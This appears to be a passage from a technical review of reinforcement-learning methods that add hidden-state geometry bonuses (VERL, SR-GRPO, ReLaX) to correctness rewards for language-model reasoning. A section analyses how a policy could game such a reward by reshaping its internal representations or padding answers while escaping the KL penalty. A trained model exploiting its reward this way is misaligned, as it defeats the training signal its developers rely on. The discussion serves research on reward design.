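VERL (Velocity-Exploiting Rank-Learning) keeps the reward for correct answers. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, use the effective rank of an answer's hidden states as a measure of exploration, meaning how widely the model searches. They also track how the rank changes as the answer gets longer. If rₜ is the effective rank after the t-th stretch of text, then in simplified form:

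velocity: vₜ = rₜ − rₜ₋₁
acceleration: aₜ = vₜ − vₜ₋₁

An answer whose rank goes from 10 to 18, 24 and 28 has velocities of 8, 6 and 4 and an acceleration of −2. VERL smooths the velocity with a moving average and treats it as a measure of exploitation, meaning how quickly the model builds on the line of reasoning it has chosen. In outline, the training signal becomes

new advantage = advantage from the checked answer + bonus(r, v)

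with the acceleration determining the balance between rank and velocity in the bonus.

This design partly reflects the fact that rank is a weak sign of correctness. Huang and colleagues found that answers with a high rank or velocity were sometimes wrong, while acceleration distinguished correct from incorrect reasoning more consistently. In the version published in July 2026, *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning*, they report almost no correlation between rank and velocity, and take this as a sign that training can improve both at once. That hypothesis is reasonable, but the correlation alone is not enough to establish it.

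VERL improved results with Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and with both GRPO and an older algorithm, PPO. Accuracy rose both when models had one attempt per problem and when they had several. The best-known gain, 21.4 percentage points on the Gaokao 2024 mathematics test, is the largest, given in the 2025 abstract as "up to" 21.4. Its reliability depends on the number of questions on the test. If there were 14, three more correct answers would produce the same gain.

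### Why a bonus is safer than a replacement

A reward based only on geometry replaces correctness as the training goal, so if the policy finds wrong answers with a high rank, training makes them more common. If rank is instead a bonus added to a correctness reward, correctness can still decide most comparisons between answers, provided that the bonus is small or goes only to correct answers.

*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) uses the second kind of bonus with a different geometric score. For a correct answer, the reward is

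rᵢ = base reward + β · max(0, cᵢ − c̄)

where cᵢ measures how well a vector derived from the answer lines up with a reference vector, and c̄ is the average over the correct answers in the group. Using stable rank as the score, with a base reward of 1 and β = 0.2, the four answers from earlier would have these advantages:

| Answer | Stable rank | Advantage from stable rank alone | Advantage from correctness plus bonus |
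|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | −0.82 | 0.90 |
| Correct | 3 | 0.00 | 1.09 |
| Wrong | 5 | 1.63 | −1.00 |
| Wrong | 2 | −0.82 | −1.00 |

Only correct answers receive the bonus, so the third answer, which is wrong, gets none. If every answer received a bonus of 0.5 times its stable rank on top of the reward for correctness, the third answer would earn 2.5, as much as the better of the two correct answers.

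The bonus still favors some correct answers over others. According to the derivation in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, one small update changes the average score of correct answers by approximately the learning rate times the covariance between advantage and score. This covariance is never negative under this reward. If a geometric score favors odd but correct answers, training will make them more common.

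GRPO's normalization also causes a problem when all the answers to an easy prompt are correct. Only the bonus then distinguishes the answers, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges these differences to the usual size, however small β is. On such prompts, the policy effectively trains on geometry alone. Adding the bonus after normalization, as VERL does by changing the advantage, avoids this problem.

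A checked reward can also miss flaws in the reasoning. It usually depends only on the final answer, so a policy could pad its reasoning or make it harder to read without losing any reward.

### A related signal in ReLaX

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ReLaX*, go further and change the hidden states directly. Their measure tracks how these states change from token to token. They pass each last-layer state through a small network, which they train once and then freeze, and fit a matrix that predicts each output from the previous one. Their score, dynamic spectral dispersion, is the variance of the sizes of the matrix's eigenvalues.

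Dispersion differs from rank, and the two can move in opposite directions. Four eigenvalues of 1 form the most even spectrum possible but have a dispersion of zero, while eigenvalues of 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a dispersion of 0.25. Both measures are meant to detect when a model's computations become too uniform.

Under plain GRPO, dispersion fell quickly within the first 50 steps in two models that handle images and text. ReLaX counters this with a loss term that rewards dispersion only in answers with a positive advantage. It also applies the KL penalty only to answers whose dispersion exceeds a threshold. With Qwen2.5-3B, ReLaX averaged 31.6% accuracy on six mathematics tests, compared with 26.0% for plain GRPO.

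The method's ablations are more informative about optimization pressure. When Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the dispersion term in a 3-billion-parameter model, the reward was highest at 0.1. It was slightly higher than with plain GRPO at 0.3, and lower at 1.0. In another model, applying the term to all answers regardless of their advantage made training collapse, and accuracy fell below that of the original model.

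### Two ways to raise one's own score

When a language model's hidden states determine its reward, the policy can raise its score by writing different text or by representing the same text differently. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes answer y, and s(y) the score of its hidden states for that answer. The slope of the average score with respect to the model's weights has two parts:

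∇ Σ π(y) s(y) = Σ s(y) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇s(y)

The first part changes which answers the model writes, and the second changes its internal geometry. SR-GRPO removes the second part by computing stable rank with the frozen original model, so the policy can raise the score only through its text. ReLaX deliberately includes the second part by training the model to make its hidden states more dispersed.

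A third option is to score the current policy's hidden states but treat the score as a constant when computing gradients, as VERL appears to do. The update then contains only the policy-gradient term, so nothing directly pushes the geometry of the hidden states toward a higher score. The geometry can still drift as the weights change. In plain GRPO, a drift that multiplies every score by the same factor leaves the advantages unchanged and so brings no benefit.

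Where the second part is present, a model could raise its rank without changing a single word. Suppose a matrix M transforms the final hidden states h, and the unembedding matrix W becomes WM⁻¹. The token scores are

(WM⁻¹)(Mh) = Wh

exactly as before. A suitable M would raise the stable rank of the centered four-direction example from 1.38 to 4. The KL penalty would not notice, because it compares the probabilities of tokens and these haven't changed. Normalization layers make the exact trick harder in a real model, though an approximate version may be enough.

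This is mathematically possible, as is a policy that fills its answers with unrelated words to spread out the hidden states, but nobody seems to have observed either in a language model trained on rank. SR-GRPO's frozen scorer does not protect against the second strategy. The method's only defense is the KL penalty, whose weight the paper gives as 0.01 in one place and 0.04 in another.

Researchers have observed milder problems, including the harm from a high weight in ReLaX. Zhang and colleagues found another when they trained an image-and-text model with a bonus for less predictable tokens. The text became less predictable and dispersion rose, but performance fell. This is a form of decoupling, although the bonus targeted the tokens and not the hidden states.

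Hidden states can also support training without a spectral reward. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) trains a small probe to predict the checked reward from hidden states, and uses the prediction in place of the group average. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) trains a small reward model on hidden states, after finding that a linear function of them could identify correct reasoning with high accuracy. Such a function can use the direction in which correctness is encoded, which every rank measure ignores. It could still become unreliable if a policy were trained against it for long enough.

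### Rewarding rank when training lowers it

Li et al. and You et al. found that rank fell during reward training while pass@16 improved, which seems to conflict with the successes of SR-GRPO and VERL. But Huang et al. report that under plain GRPO, effective rank measured across a whole validation set rose with the validation score.

| Study | Model that encodes the text | Text | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
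| Li and colleagues | current policy | fixed web passages | effective rank falls |
| Huang and colleagues | current policy | the policy's own answers | effective rank rises |
| Zhang and colleagues | current policy | the policy's own answers | dispersion falls |
| Tang and Yang | original model | the policy's own answers | higher stable rank is rewarded |

Much of the conflict could come from measuring rank on different text. During training, a policy may come to represent any given passage in fewer directions while its answers become longer or more varied, so that rank falls on web text and rises on its own answers. A researcher could test this by saving the model and its answers before and after training, then computing the rank of each model on each set of answers. Cutting the answers to the same length and using one formula for rank throughout would remove two confounders.

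If rank still fell, a modest bonus for higher rank might usefully offset the fall, provided that higher rank helps a model search for solutions, as Li and colleagues suggest. The benefit should then be largest when the model gets hundreds of attempts at a problem. VERL's improvement with several attempts fits this explanation, but many other ways of making answers more varied could produce the same improvement.

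The fall in rank may also be harmless, and the bonus may help for reasons unrelated to rank. Rewarding a *low* rank in a matched run would be a good test, as it was for the entropy term in image models. Existing results hint that it may not be settled whether to reward high or low rank. *Reasoning as Attractor Dynamics* (2026) samples several answers and weights them by a score based on spectral entropy, apparently favoring low values. It raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5 on arithmetic word problems from 84.7% to 90.1%. Tang and Yang also improved a Phi-3.5 model's average accuracy, but by choosing answers with a high stable rank. The measures and tasks differ, so both results can be right, but there still seem to be no independent replications of SR-GRPO and VERL that test both directions.
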